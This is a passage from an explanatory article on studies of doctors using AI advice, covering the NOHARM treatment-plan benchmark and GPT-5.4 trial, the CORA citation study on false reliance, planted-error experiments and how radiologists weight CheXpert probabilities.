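None of the five serial users was right more often than PULSE alone. At least two of the six concurrent users were right more often than PULSE, by two and four cases out of 82. Those margins could be due to chance, but a doctor can only outperform a model by sometimes disagreeing with it. Doctors in the serial group wrote down a diagnosis before reading PULSE's answer, but they still gave up most of their independent judgement once they had read it.

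## Generalists answering specialist questions with GPT-5.4

A doctor can also get good advice and leave it out of the treatment plan. This happened often in an April 2026 trial in which 101 US doctors wrote plans with and without OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Their plans were better when they had the model, but leading models working alone still scored higher. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which was added to the paper in 2026, and the benchmark that supplied its cases and scoring.

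### A hundred questions to specialists

NOHARM stands for Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine. Its 100 cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist answers after reading the records. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. Her next dose is due in two weeks. She wants to continue, and her doctor asks the specialist whether she can.

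The researchers changed details to protect the patients' identities. In 61% of cases, specialists also added missing facts or made small changes to the recommended care. The cases are therefore tidier than real records, though still messier than exam questions.

Models and doctors answer with a written plan instead of choosing from a list. The plan needs no particular structure, according to the developer instructions in ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, which hosts the benchmark. To grade the plans, the team needed a list of sensible and harmful actions a plan might contain. Eight language models proposed 17,278 actions, which the team merged into 4,249, or about 42 per case.

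Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9. A plan should include actions rated 7 or higher and leave out those rated 3 or lower. Actions rated 4 to 6 are equivocal, so including or omitting them doesn't count as a harmful error. A mistake could do mild harm if the action is rated 3 or 7, moderate harm if it is rated 2 or 8, and severe harm if it is rated 1 or 9. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

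Language models then check each plan against the list. In a test on 1,410 judgements, they agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

### Scoring a plan for a urinary infection

Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with a simple urinary infection. A good plan includes a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. A bad one might include an unnecessary scan, an opioid painkiller or a trip to the emergency department. The ratings in this table and the kidney blood test are invented to show the arithmetic.

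| Action | Rating | Error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for five days | 8 | Leaving it out | 8 |
| Advice on when to come back | 8 | Leaving it out | 8 |
| Urine test | 7 | Leaving it out | 1 |
| Kidney blood test | 5 | None | 1/3 |
| Scan | 3 | Including it | 1 |
| Opioid painkiller | 2 | Including it | 8 |

Mild errors have a weight of 1, moderate errors 8 and severe errors 24. Equivocal actions have a weight of one third. Precision is the weighted share of the plan's actions that are appropriate, and recall is the weighted share of all appropriate actions that the plan includes. The final score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low.

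Suppose a doctor orders the urine test and the antibiotic but forgets the advice, an error of omission. Everything in the plan is appropriate, so precision is 100%, but recall is 9/17, or 53%, and the score is 69%. A second doctor includes all three appropriate actions but adds the opioid, an error of commission. Recall is 100%, precision is 17/25, or 68%, and the score is 81%. The omission lowers the score more, even though the two mistakes have the same weight.

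### What models leave out

The main analysis covered 20 general and medical language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Their plans contained at least one potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. So a model whose recommendations are all sensible can still be unsafe if a doctor treats its answer as complete, because the answer doesn't show what is missing.

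The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates, with no significant differences between them. AMBOSS, which makes one of the tools, LiSA, reports in its announcement *Independent benchmark* (2026) that LiSA had the 2.9% error rate and the highest score, 86.15%. A prompt asking for complete recommendations improved the general models' results but made the clinical tools' slightly worse. The improvement suggests that some of the general models' omissions came from giving shorter answers than the test required.

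For comparison, the researchers scored a plan that did nothing, and it risked severe harm in 37% of cases. These errors are all omissions, because the plan included no treatment. In the other 63% of cases, there was no single action whose omission all three physicians considered severe.

Every model did better than doing nothing, but doing nothing is a weak baseline. These patients' doctors had already written to a specialist, and most of the problems were puzzling rather than urgent. The error rates also describe what could happen if someone followed a model's plan exactly, which no patient did. It would be more useful to compare the models' plans with the plan a doctor would otherwise have written.

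### The randomized study

Wu and colleagues recruited attending physicians, who have finished their specialist training, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. In this crossover study, each doctor handled two cases under each of three conditions:

- Conventional resources: web searches and medical reference works, but no AI tools.
- AI-assisted: a chat window with GPT-5.4, the best model at the time when given a prompt asking for a concise but complete plan.
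- Any resource: whatever the doctor liked, including chatbots and clinical AI products.

This produced 606 plans, 202 for each condition. The doctors received almost the same instructions as the models, including the request for a complete plan.

Scores were higher, by a statistically significant margin, in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources. Wu and colleagues call the gains modest. Carryover could have made them look smaller, because a doctor who has just read a thorough plan by GPT-5.4 may write a more thorough one for the next patient without AI. The researchers varied the order of the conditions to balance this effect, but that does not remove it.

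The transcripts contain messages to GPT-5.4 from only 72 of the 101 doctors. The other 29 each had two cases in the AI-assisted condition, so doctors wrote at least 58 of the 202 plans in that condition without consulting the model provided. This lowers the measured benefit. If GPT-5.4 added 10 points to the score of every doctor who used it, but only 70% did, the average for the condition would rise by 7 points.

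The researchers therefore also compared plans by whether the doctor had actually used AI, and found a larger gap. But this comparison is not randomized, because the doctors chose whether to use it. Suppose GPT-5.4 had no effect on scores, careful doctors scored 70 and hurried ones 50, and only careful doctors used it. AI users would still score higher on average.

The bias could also run in the opposite direction if doctors mainly used the model when they were stuck. The analysis adjusts for differences between doctors and between cases, but it can't fully account for why a doctor opened the chat for a particular patient. Wu and colleagues call this comparison "exploratory and non-causal". The same problem affects their finding that only some of the tools doctors chose in the any-resource condition were associated with better scores.

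The comparison by assigned condition is therefore the better evidence that access to GPT-5.4 helped, but it does not show how much doctors would gain if they all used it.

### Good suggestions that never reached the plan

Even doctors who used AI scored lower than leading models alone. But in the earlier GPT-4 trial on treatment decisions, assisted doctors and the model had "comparable scores", according to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Better Together* (2025).

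In the transcripts of 222 cases in which a doctor wrote to GPT-5.4, the model often suggested appropriate actions that the doctor then left out of their answer. Some of the value of the model's advice was therefore lost after the doctor had received it. Doctors also included appropriate actions that the model had not mentioned.

Doctors sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, with a range of 1 to 9. Those who sent more did not score higher (the correlation was −0.08, which could be due to chance). This is no evidence that longer conversations would help, but harder cases may have led to both more messages and lower scores, which could hide a benefit.

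In the study, models also reviewed each other's plans, which helped only when the final reviewer was a strong model. Having a model review another model's plan worked better than having it review its own, by 2.6 points on average, probably because different models make different mistakes. When a doctor works with a chatbot, the doctor is the final reviewer, so the chatbot's good suggestions help only if the doctor uses them.

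### Would doctors do better to accept everything?

Wu and colleagues calculated what would have happened if doctors had added every GPT-5.4 recommendation to their own plans. The combined plans would have outscored both the doctors' plans and GPT-5.4 as the doctors had used it. The researchers take this as a sign that people and models make complementary errors, and that combining their work better could bring large gains.

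The scoring makes this result much easier to achieve than it sounds. Let A be the weight of the appropriate actions in a plan, T the weight of all its listed actions, and R the weight of every appropriate action for the case. Leaving aside half credit for partly correct actions, the score is:

F1 = 2A / (T + R)

Adding suggestions increases T by their full weight and A by the weight of the appropriate ones, so the score rises whenever the appropriate share of the added weight is more than half the current score. A score of 60% rises if just over 30% of the weight the doctor adds is appropriate. Even a score of 86%, LiSA's average, would rise if the share were 44%.

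The urinary infection case shows how this can affect a patient. In the table, the doctor who forgot to advise the patient on when to come back receives different suggestions from a model.

| Plan | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urine test and antibiotic | 100% | 53% | 69% |
| The same, plus six equivocal tests | 82% | 53% | 64% |
| The same, plus the advice and six equivocal tests | 89% | 100% | 94% |
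| The same, plus the advice and the opioid | 68% | 100% | 81% |

The six equivocal tests lower the doctor's score by five points if the doctor gains nothing else from the model. If they come with the missing advice, the score rises by 25 points. The score still rises when the suggestions include an opioid that the patient should not have, because the same batch contains the advice.

Equivocal actions lower the score so little because their weight is small, and it would take 72 of them to equal one severe error. An action that is missing from the list doesn't lower the score at all, since precision counts only actions that match the list. Wu and colleagues chose the weights because they gave stable rankings of the models. That is sensible for a leaderboard, but a doctor can't use the weights to judge how many doubtful tests are worth one vital test.

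They also tried a penalty for very long answers, which barely changed the ranking of the models. A length penalty could matter more for combined plans, because a combined plan is usually longer than either of the plans it came from.

Some tests of medical reasoning do not penalize excess suggestions. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by the physician blogger allenlimd, criticizes one such scoring guide, which Brodeur and colleagues used in a paper in *Science*. The guide awarded points for 22 items and deducted none for excess or wrong tests, so a model could earn most of the points by listing everything. NOHARM does penalize excess, which makes its scores harder to inflate, but the penalty is too weak for a high score to show that doctors should accept every suggestion.

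The physicians rated only medical harm to the patient, not the cost of an action or the time it takes. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* describes a study that priced the plans of 24 AI systems for 200 real patient visits. The tests and referrals in the AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 in the treating doctors' plans. Systems built for medicine did not produce cheaper plans than general chatbots, and asking for cost-conscious plans reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. The study did not establish how many of the extra tests would have helped patients, but a doctor who accepted every AI recommendation would probably order much more than doctors do now.

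Some plans also can't be combined. For the woman with melanoma, GPT-5.5 recommended holding the next dose of nivolumab and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the infusion more slowly, with medicines to reduce the reaction. If a doctor favoured one course and the model recommended the other, someone would have to choose. Adding all of the model's advice to the doctor's plan would also add the advice that was wrong.

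Finally, the combined plans beat GPT-5.4 "as used", meaning its answers to the doctors' own messages. A doctor who asks only whether the melanoma patient can have her next dose may get a narrow reply that omits blood tests and warning signs, so the doctor's plan can easily add something. The model might have written a fuller answer if it had received the whole case and the prompt asking for completeness. To show complementarity, the combined plans would also have to beat the model's best standalone answers.

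### Silence as an error or a judgement

The count of good suggestions that doctors left out does not depend on the combined score. Three physicians had rated the suggested actions, and leaving one out counted as an error only if they considered it appropriate. The scoring already allows for some clinical restraint, since a doctor who left out an equivocal test was not penalized and gained slightly in precision.

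But a doctor may have left out an action because they overlooked it, considered and rejected it, or thought it too obvious to write down. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A doctor who tells every patient on an antibiotic when to come back may see no reason to write that in a plan for a study. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their grader was strict and often counted an implied action as missing. The instructions asked for a complete plan, so the doctors had some reason to include such things, but leaving them out would not harm any patient.

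AMBOSS tells its customers that clinicians "frequently ignored valuable AI recommendations". The transcripts show that the recommendations appeared and that the doctors' plans lacked them, but not whether the doctors read the recommendations or why they left them out.

The rating helps distinguish a mistake from a reasonable difference in judgment. If all three physicians gave an action a 9, leaving it out is hard to defend as a matter of preference. At 7, the expected harm is mild and another doctor might reasonably disagree. The weights reflect this difference by counting a severe omission 24 times as much as a mild one. However, the raters judged actions on a prepared list, mostly from the viewpoint of specialists at academic hospitals. Approving a harmless test on a list is easier than deciding it is worth ordering for a patient in a busy clinic.

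According to Stanford Health Policy's account of the cost study, doctors ordered no tests in two thirds of the visits, and every AI system recommended testing in those visits. Some of these doctors probably missed something, while others had examined the patient and decided that no test was needed. The notes may look the same in both cases.

A follow-up trial could separate these explanations by showing doctors the suggestions they had left out and asking them to accept or reject each one and explain why. If they accepted most of the highly rated actions, the omissions were probably oversights, and a simple checklist might recover much of the lost value. If they rejected those actions for good reasons, the list of appropriate actions would need correcting.

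## Cited sources and wrong advice: when doctors give up a correct answer

Doctors in the GPT-5.4 trial often left good suggestions out of their plans, but doctors can also make the opposite mistake and give up a correct answer because a model disagrees with it. Some developers build retrieval-augmented models, which look up documents and cite them in their answers, so that doctors can check advice before they act on it. In a 2026 study, such a model raised the accuracy of 46 doctors from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the model gave a wrong answer and a citation seemed to support that answer, doctors who had started with the right one abandoned it in 15 of 23 cases.

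### Answers with passages attached

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), a system that answers questions about skin disease. For each question, one language model searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, then checks whether the passages it found are sufficient. If they aren't, it rewords the query and tries again, for up to three rounds. A second model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, receives the ten best passages, picks an answer and lists the passages it used. The researchers chose Llama 4 Scout because a clinic could run it on its own computers.

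The doctors came from 21 countries, and all but three had finished their specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question unaided, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. After marking whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they kept or changed their own. The researchers highlighted the relevant sentences and hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that a respected title could not sway the doctors. They did not tell the doctors that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

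After seeing CORA's output, doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. Accuracy improved for 37 doctors, stayed the same for eight and fell for one.

### Two reliance rates

The rise in accuracy combines the benefit of following good advice with the harm of following bad advice. Chanda and colleagues measured these separately, using two rates from earlier research:

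- Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the doctor was wrong at first and the model was right. It is the share of these in which the doctor adopted the model's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. It is the share of these in which the doctor kept their own answer.

Ideally, both would be 100%. The published counts show how many decisions fall into each group.

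| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Doctor wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

Doctors adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where doing so would have helped, so relative AI reliance was 64.3%. They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where it was right and CORA's was wrong, so relative self-reliance was 64.6%.

The table also shows that CORA alone would have given 644 right answers out of 736, or 87.5%. Elsewhere, the paper reports that three doctors rated each of 192 questions and that the majority saw a supportive citation for 80.2% of them. CORA was right on 92.9% of those and 65.8% of the rest, which again comes to 87.5%. Doctors with CORA therefore scored about five points lower than CORA alone, and the study found no complementarity.

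Most of that gap came from under-reliance. Sixty-one times, doctors rejected right advice that would have corrected their mistake, and 17 times they gave up a right answer for wrong advice. In the other six reversals, doctors changed a right answer even though CORA had agreed with it. These counts weight all mistakes equally, but Chanda and colleagues consider abandoning a right answer the more dangerous error.

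The two rates exclude the 517 decisions in which doctor and model were both right or both wrong, so they cannot measure how much a tool helps overall. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to measure reliance, lists the rates among several competing approaches and finds little research on whether these approaches work across different fields.

### When a citation looks supportive

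Both rates changed sharply with the doctor's opinion of the citations.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | None judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support the advice, doctors changed their answers to match it 77% of the time if the advice was right and 65% of the time if it was wrong. This 12-point difference could be due to chance. So once doctors had accepted a citation, they showed little further ability to tell right advice from wrong.

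The doctors' judgement of the citations partly separated good advice from bad. The published percentages imply that doctors judged that a citation supported about 81% of CORA's right answers, but also half of its wrong ones (46 of 92).

Yet following a well-supported answer was reasonable. Of the 144 cases in the first column of the table, where either the doctor or CORA was right but not both, CORA was right in 121. A doctor who always switched to CORA's answer in these cases would have gained 121 right answers and lost 23. Even when no citation looked supportive, CORA was right in 50 of 75. Telling doctors to be more sceptical might have saved some of the 23 answers but lost many of the 121. To save the former without losing the latter, doctors would have needed some way to tell when CORA was wrong.

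A citation often can't show whether a model's answer is correct. Suppose a model tells Maria's doctor that she has a muscle strain and cites a textbook passage saying that strains are a common cause of calf pain. The passage is accurate and relevant, but it would be equally true if Maria had a blood clot. Her doctor needs a passage on how to tell a strain from a clot. Chanda and colleagues suggest that future systems should indicate whether a source proves the answer or merely covers the same subject, and warn the doctor when the search found little.

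### Other explanations for the CORA results

Some of the improvement could have come from doctors reconsidering their answers, as in the trial of customized GPT-4, but this probably mattered little. In the 44 decisions where the doctor's first answer and CORA's were both wrong, no doctor ended up with the right answer. If reconsidering alone fixed many mistakes, it should have fixed a few of these, although the questions may have been unusually hard.

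It is less clear whether doctors needed CORA's answer at all. No group received the passages alone or an ordinary search engine, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from having good reference material.

The link between citations and wrong decisions may have another explanation. The researchers did not randomly assign supportive citations. Doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found it convincing may have read the passages generously. Doctors were instructed to judge support separately from whether they believed the answer, but that is hard to do. Chanda and colleagues write that displaying citations "made an incorrect answer look grounded", but showing that the citations caused this would require a group that saw CORA's answers without them. The researchers propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with sources that support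 them, sources that only match the topic, sources that contradict them, or no sources.

The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The confidence interval for the rate at which doctors resisted it is 17.2% to 52.6% when a citation looked supportive, and 79.2% to 100% without one. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

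Finally, the researchers used only the 45.5% of their questions for which the search had found sufficient material. Questions about unusual patients would often fall outside that group. Access to the documents raised Llama 4's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points on the study's exam-style questions, compared with 10.9 points on recent case reports that the model could not have seen in training. For the exam-style questions, the citations mainly added a way to check the answer.

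### Experiments with planted errors

CORA tended to make mistakes on hard questions. Without help, doctors were right on 52% of the questions that CORA got wrong and 73% of those it got right. Researchers can avoid this overlap between wrong advice and hard questions by planting errors in the advice instead of relying on the AI's own mistakes.

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. They judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary AI model, and three with predictions from a model trained to be biased. The models analysed chest X-rays and were not language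 models. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the X-ray that influenced the prediction.

Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians did worse with the biased predictions than with no AI. Adding heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of that loss (interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may therefore have had no effect, or they may have undone more than half of the harm.

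The heatmaps did contain evidence of the bias. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, with a heatmap that highlighted low bone density. Another model predicted heart failure for overweight people, and its heatmap highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). To use that evidence, a clinician had to work out that the highlighted area stood in for age or weight, and that the model was therefore ignoring the disease. Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67% of participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased.

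Jabbour's team suggested that explanations in words might work better than heatmaps. Language models can write such explanations. In a later study of rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced doctors diagnosed better with a model's suggestions, but biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

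Training doctors to question AI is another possible remedy. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive the original recommendations and 22 a version with deliberate errors in three vignettes.

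Doctors given the original recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered ones averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the altered ones, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (interval 10.0 to 26.6).

These averages cover all six vignettes, although only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect how doctors did on the other three, they lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points, and accuracy on the first diagnosis by about 37 points, in the vignettes where they appeared. But the errors could also have affected the other vignettes, for example by making doctors distrust good advice.

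The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors after a 20-hour course. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors with the altered advice did worse than they would have done alone. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate trial by Qazi and colleagues, did include such a group. The altered advice contained errors in every second case, far more often than a good model's would, so the size of the effect in each flawed case matters more than the overall averages.

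Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

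### Why a good explanation can support a wrong answer

A language model can argue for almost any answer, so a convincing argument from one is weak evidence that the answer is right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 US adults. For each of 12 factual questions, the researchers had ChatGPT write one explanation of why the right answer was right and another of why the wrong answer was right. They then showed people a right or wrong answer with an explanation, with links to three sources, with both or with neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the model.

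| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Model wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

People followed wrong answers so often because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often, while sources on their own increased agreement with right answers by about six points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by ten.

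The two studies used different sources, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Kim and colleagues used real web pages that tended to be accurate, so a reader could find a page that contradicted a wrong answer. The doctors in the CORA study saw only the passages that CORA had cited for its own answer, which were less likely to include one that supported a different answer.

Sources also help only people who read them, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. For those who don't, a link may just make the answer look more reliable. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) tested this by attaching either relevant citations or citations picked at random from other people's questions. People said they trusted answers more with citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations reported less trust, perhaps because they found problems or because they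 were suspicious to begin with. The experiment did not measure what people decided.

An explanation can help people reject a wrong answer if it contradicts itself. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one explanation named skin as having a higher percentage of water than lungs, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. A more capable model would probably contradict itself less often, so lay readers would lose one of the few clues they can use to spot a wrong answer.

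The same pattern appears in a medical task. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to decide whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, starting either without AI or with it, depending on their group. The AI was right about ten of the images. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can analyse images.

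With the prediction alone, accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points on images the AI got right and fell by 14.6 on those it got wrong. With GPT-4V's explanation, it rose by 13.4 points and fell by 21.1. GPT-4V had to explain whatever the other model had predicted, so when that model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, the explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves, which are a real warning sign of melanoma.

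The explanation therefore raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by another 6.5 when it was wrong. On these figures, explanations improve average accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The AI in the experiment was right 83% of the time, so people with explanations did better overall, although nothing suggests that they got better at spotting its mistakes.

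Other experiments had similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations slightly improved people's decisions overall, but their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used the same two rates as the CORA study and found that example-based explanations raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance. We would expect this if explanations increase trust in advice whether it is right or wrong. Better judgement would raise at least one of the rates without lowering the other.

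### Whether expertise or reasoning helps

Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care doctors to name the disease in photographs. Wrong AI predictions hardly reduced their accuracy, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's university department, describes their expertise as a "firewall". But without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. If that rate also held for the two or three images per doctor that the AI got wrong, each doctor had on average only about 0.3 correct answers to lose. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether doctors keep correct answers when the AI is wrong.

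Better evidence that expertise affects deference comes from 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the doctors did on the same task. Even among doctors, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's prediction and GPT-4V's explanation before giving their own answer than when they answered first. Final accuracy was similar in either order.

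Some explanations do seem to help specialists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) found that explanations increased dermatologists' trust and confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy. A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), found that explanations significantly improved accuracy compared with predictions alone.

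*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result. The study randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, each of which diagnosed the same 20 cases. One group worked without AI, and the other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI (interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (interval 0.3 to 14.2).

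The reasoning did not make wrong advice more persuasive to radiologists, as it had for lay people. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time when the diagnoses came with reasoning, and 25.0% to 30.6% of the time when they came with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find a model's errors.

But asking GPT-4 to reason also changed its answers. It diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly with reasoning and 15 without, and that one extra case could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. When the researchers kept only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of reasoning was no longer significant. But that analysis also removed the cases where an explanation could matter most. With reasoning, GPT-4 was wrong on four cases, too few to show how well radiologists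 can use its reasoning to catch a mistake.

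## Radiologists who see an AI's probabilities

Whether a doctor keeps or changes an answer doesn't show how much weight the doctor gave the advice. The reliance rates in the CORA study therefore cannot distinguish a doctor who ignored the advice from one who almost followed it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured that weight by having radiologists state probabilities. They first circulated the study in 2023 and have revised it since.

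The study's AI, CheXpert, is an image classifier, not a language model. It takes a chest X-ray and outputs the probability of each of several findings. The study shows how experts combine a machine's evidence with their own. CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its probabilities did not make the radiologists more accurate on average.

### Four versions of each case

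The 227 radiologists came mostly from companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. They read X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone, the X-ray with CheXpert's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which CheXpert used.

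For each possible finding, radiologists moved a slider to show how likely it was and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Before starting, they read about CheXpert's accuracy and saw its output for fifty example patients.

In one group, 159 radiologists read different patients in each condition. Another 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats. The other 35 read 50 cases first without AI and then with it. Only the data from the two smaller groups show how a radiologist's probability for the same patient differed with and without the AI's probability.

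Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest radiologists also read every case. A finding counted as present if their average probability was above 50%. Accuracy in this study therefore means agreement with these five experts. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a shadow on the lung that can come from fluid, pus or blood) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

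### More information, same accuracy

On average, the radiologists' probabilities were 22 percentage points away from the panel's verdict, which was either 0% or 100%. Seeing the clinical history reduced this error by 4.0%, or about one percentage point. Seeing the AI's probabilities did not significantly reduce the error, with or without the history.

The radiologists did not simply ignore the AI. Their probabilities moved 18.3% closer to its predictions, and they took about 4% longer per case.

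Combining CheXpert's probabilities with the radiologists' could have been more accurate than using CheXpert alone. One common measure of accuracy is the chance that a random case with the finding gets a higher probability than a random case without it. CheXpert scored 0.85 alone and 0.88 when a statistical formula combined its probabilities with the radiologists', so the radiologists' probabilities contained information that CheXpert's did not.

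The average also includes gains and losses that cancelled out. CheXpert's predictions improved radiologists' decisions when the predictions were close to zero, but made them worse when the predictions were in the middle of the range. They helped radiologists who had been unsure, but led to worse decisions by those who had been confident that a finding was absent. A perfectly rational radiologist can disregard a useless prediction, so extra information should never make their decisions worse on average. These radiologists must therefore have combined the evidence incorrectly.

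### Bayes' rule with two weights

Bayes' rule describes how to combine evidence correctly. It is simplest with odds, where a probability of 80% becomes 4 to 1. The odds after new evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often that evidence appears in patients with the finding than in patients without it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

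log-odds after both = log-odds from own reading + log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction

Agarwal and colleagues add a weight to each term:

log-odds after both = d × log-odds from own reading + b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction

In a correct update, both weights equal 1. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist underweights the AI relative to their own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect.

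Radiologists can also use the wrong likelihood ratio. The correct ratio compares patients whose X-rays look the same to the radiologist, so that it measures only what the AI adds. A radiologist who treats the AI as an independent opinion instead uses the ratio for patients in general. This counts their shared evidence twice, because the AI and the radiologist have looked at the same image.

### One X-ray and four conclusions

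In a made-up example, 20% of patients have an airspace opacity (odds of 0.25). A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 50% (odds of 1). The AI's prediction is 33% (odds of 0.5).

If she treats the AI as independent, she takes it to have raised the odds from 0.25 to 0.5, a likelihood ratio of 2. She then doubles her own odds from 1 to 2, which is a probability of 67%. That would be correct if the AI's evidence were separate from hers, such as a blood test she had not seen, but its prediction is based on the same shadow as hers.

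The correct ratio depends on how the AI scores patients whose X-rays she would rate at 50%. Suppose there are 100 such patients, and 50 have an opacity. The AI predicts about 33% for 12 of the 50 with an opacity and 18 of the 50 without one. The likelihood ratio is 12/50 divided by 18/50, or 0.67. Of the 30 patients who get this prediction, 12 have an opacity, so the correct probability is 40%. A prediction of 33% is low for an X-ray with a visible shadow, so it should lower her estimate.

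The table also shows what happens if she gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, the study's estimate for real radiologists. The weight on her own reading makes no difference here, because the log-odds of 50% are zero.

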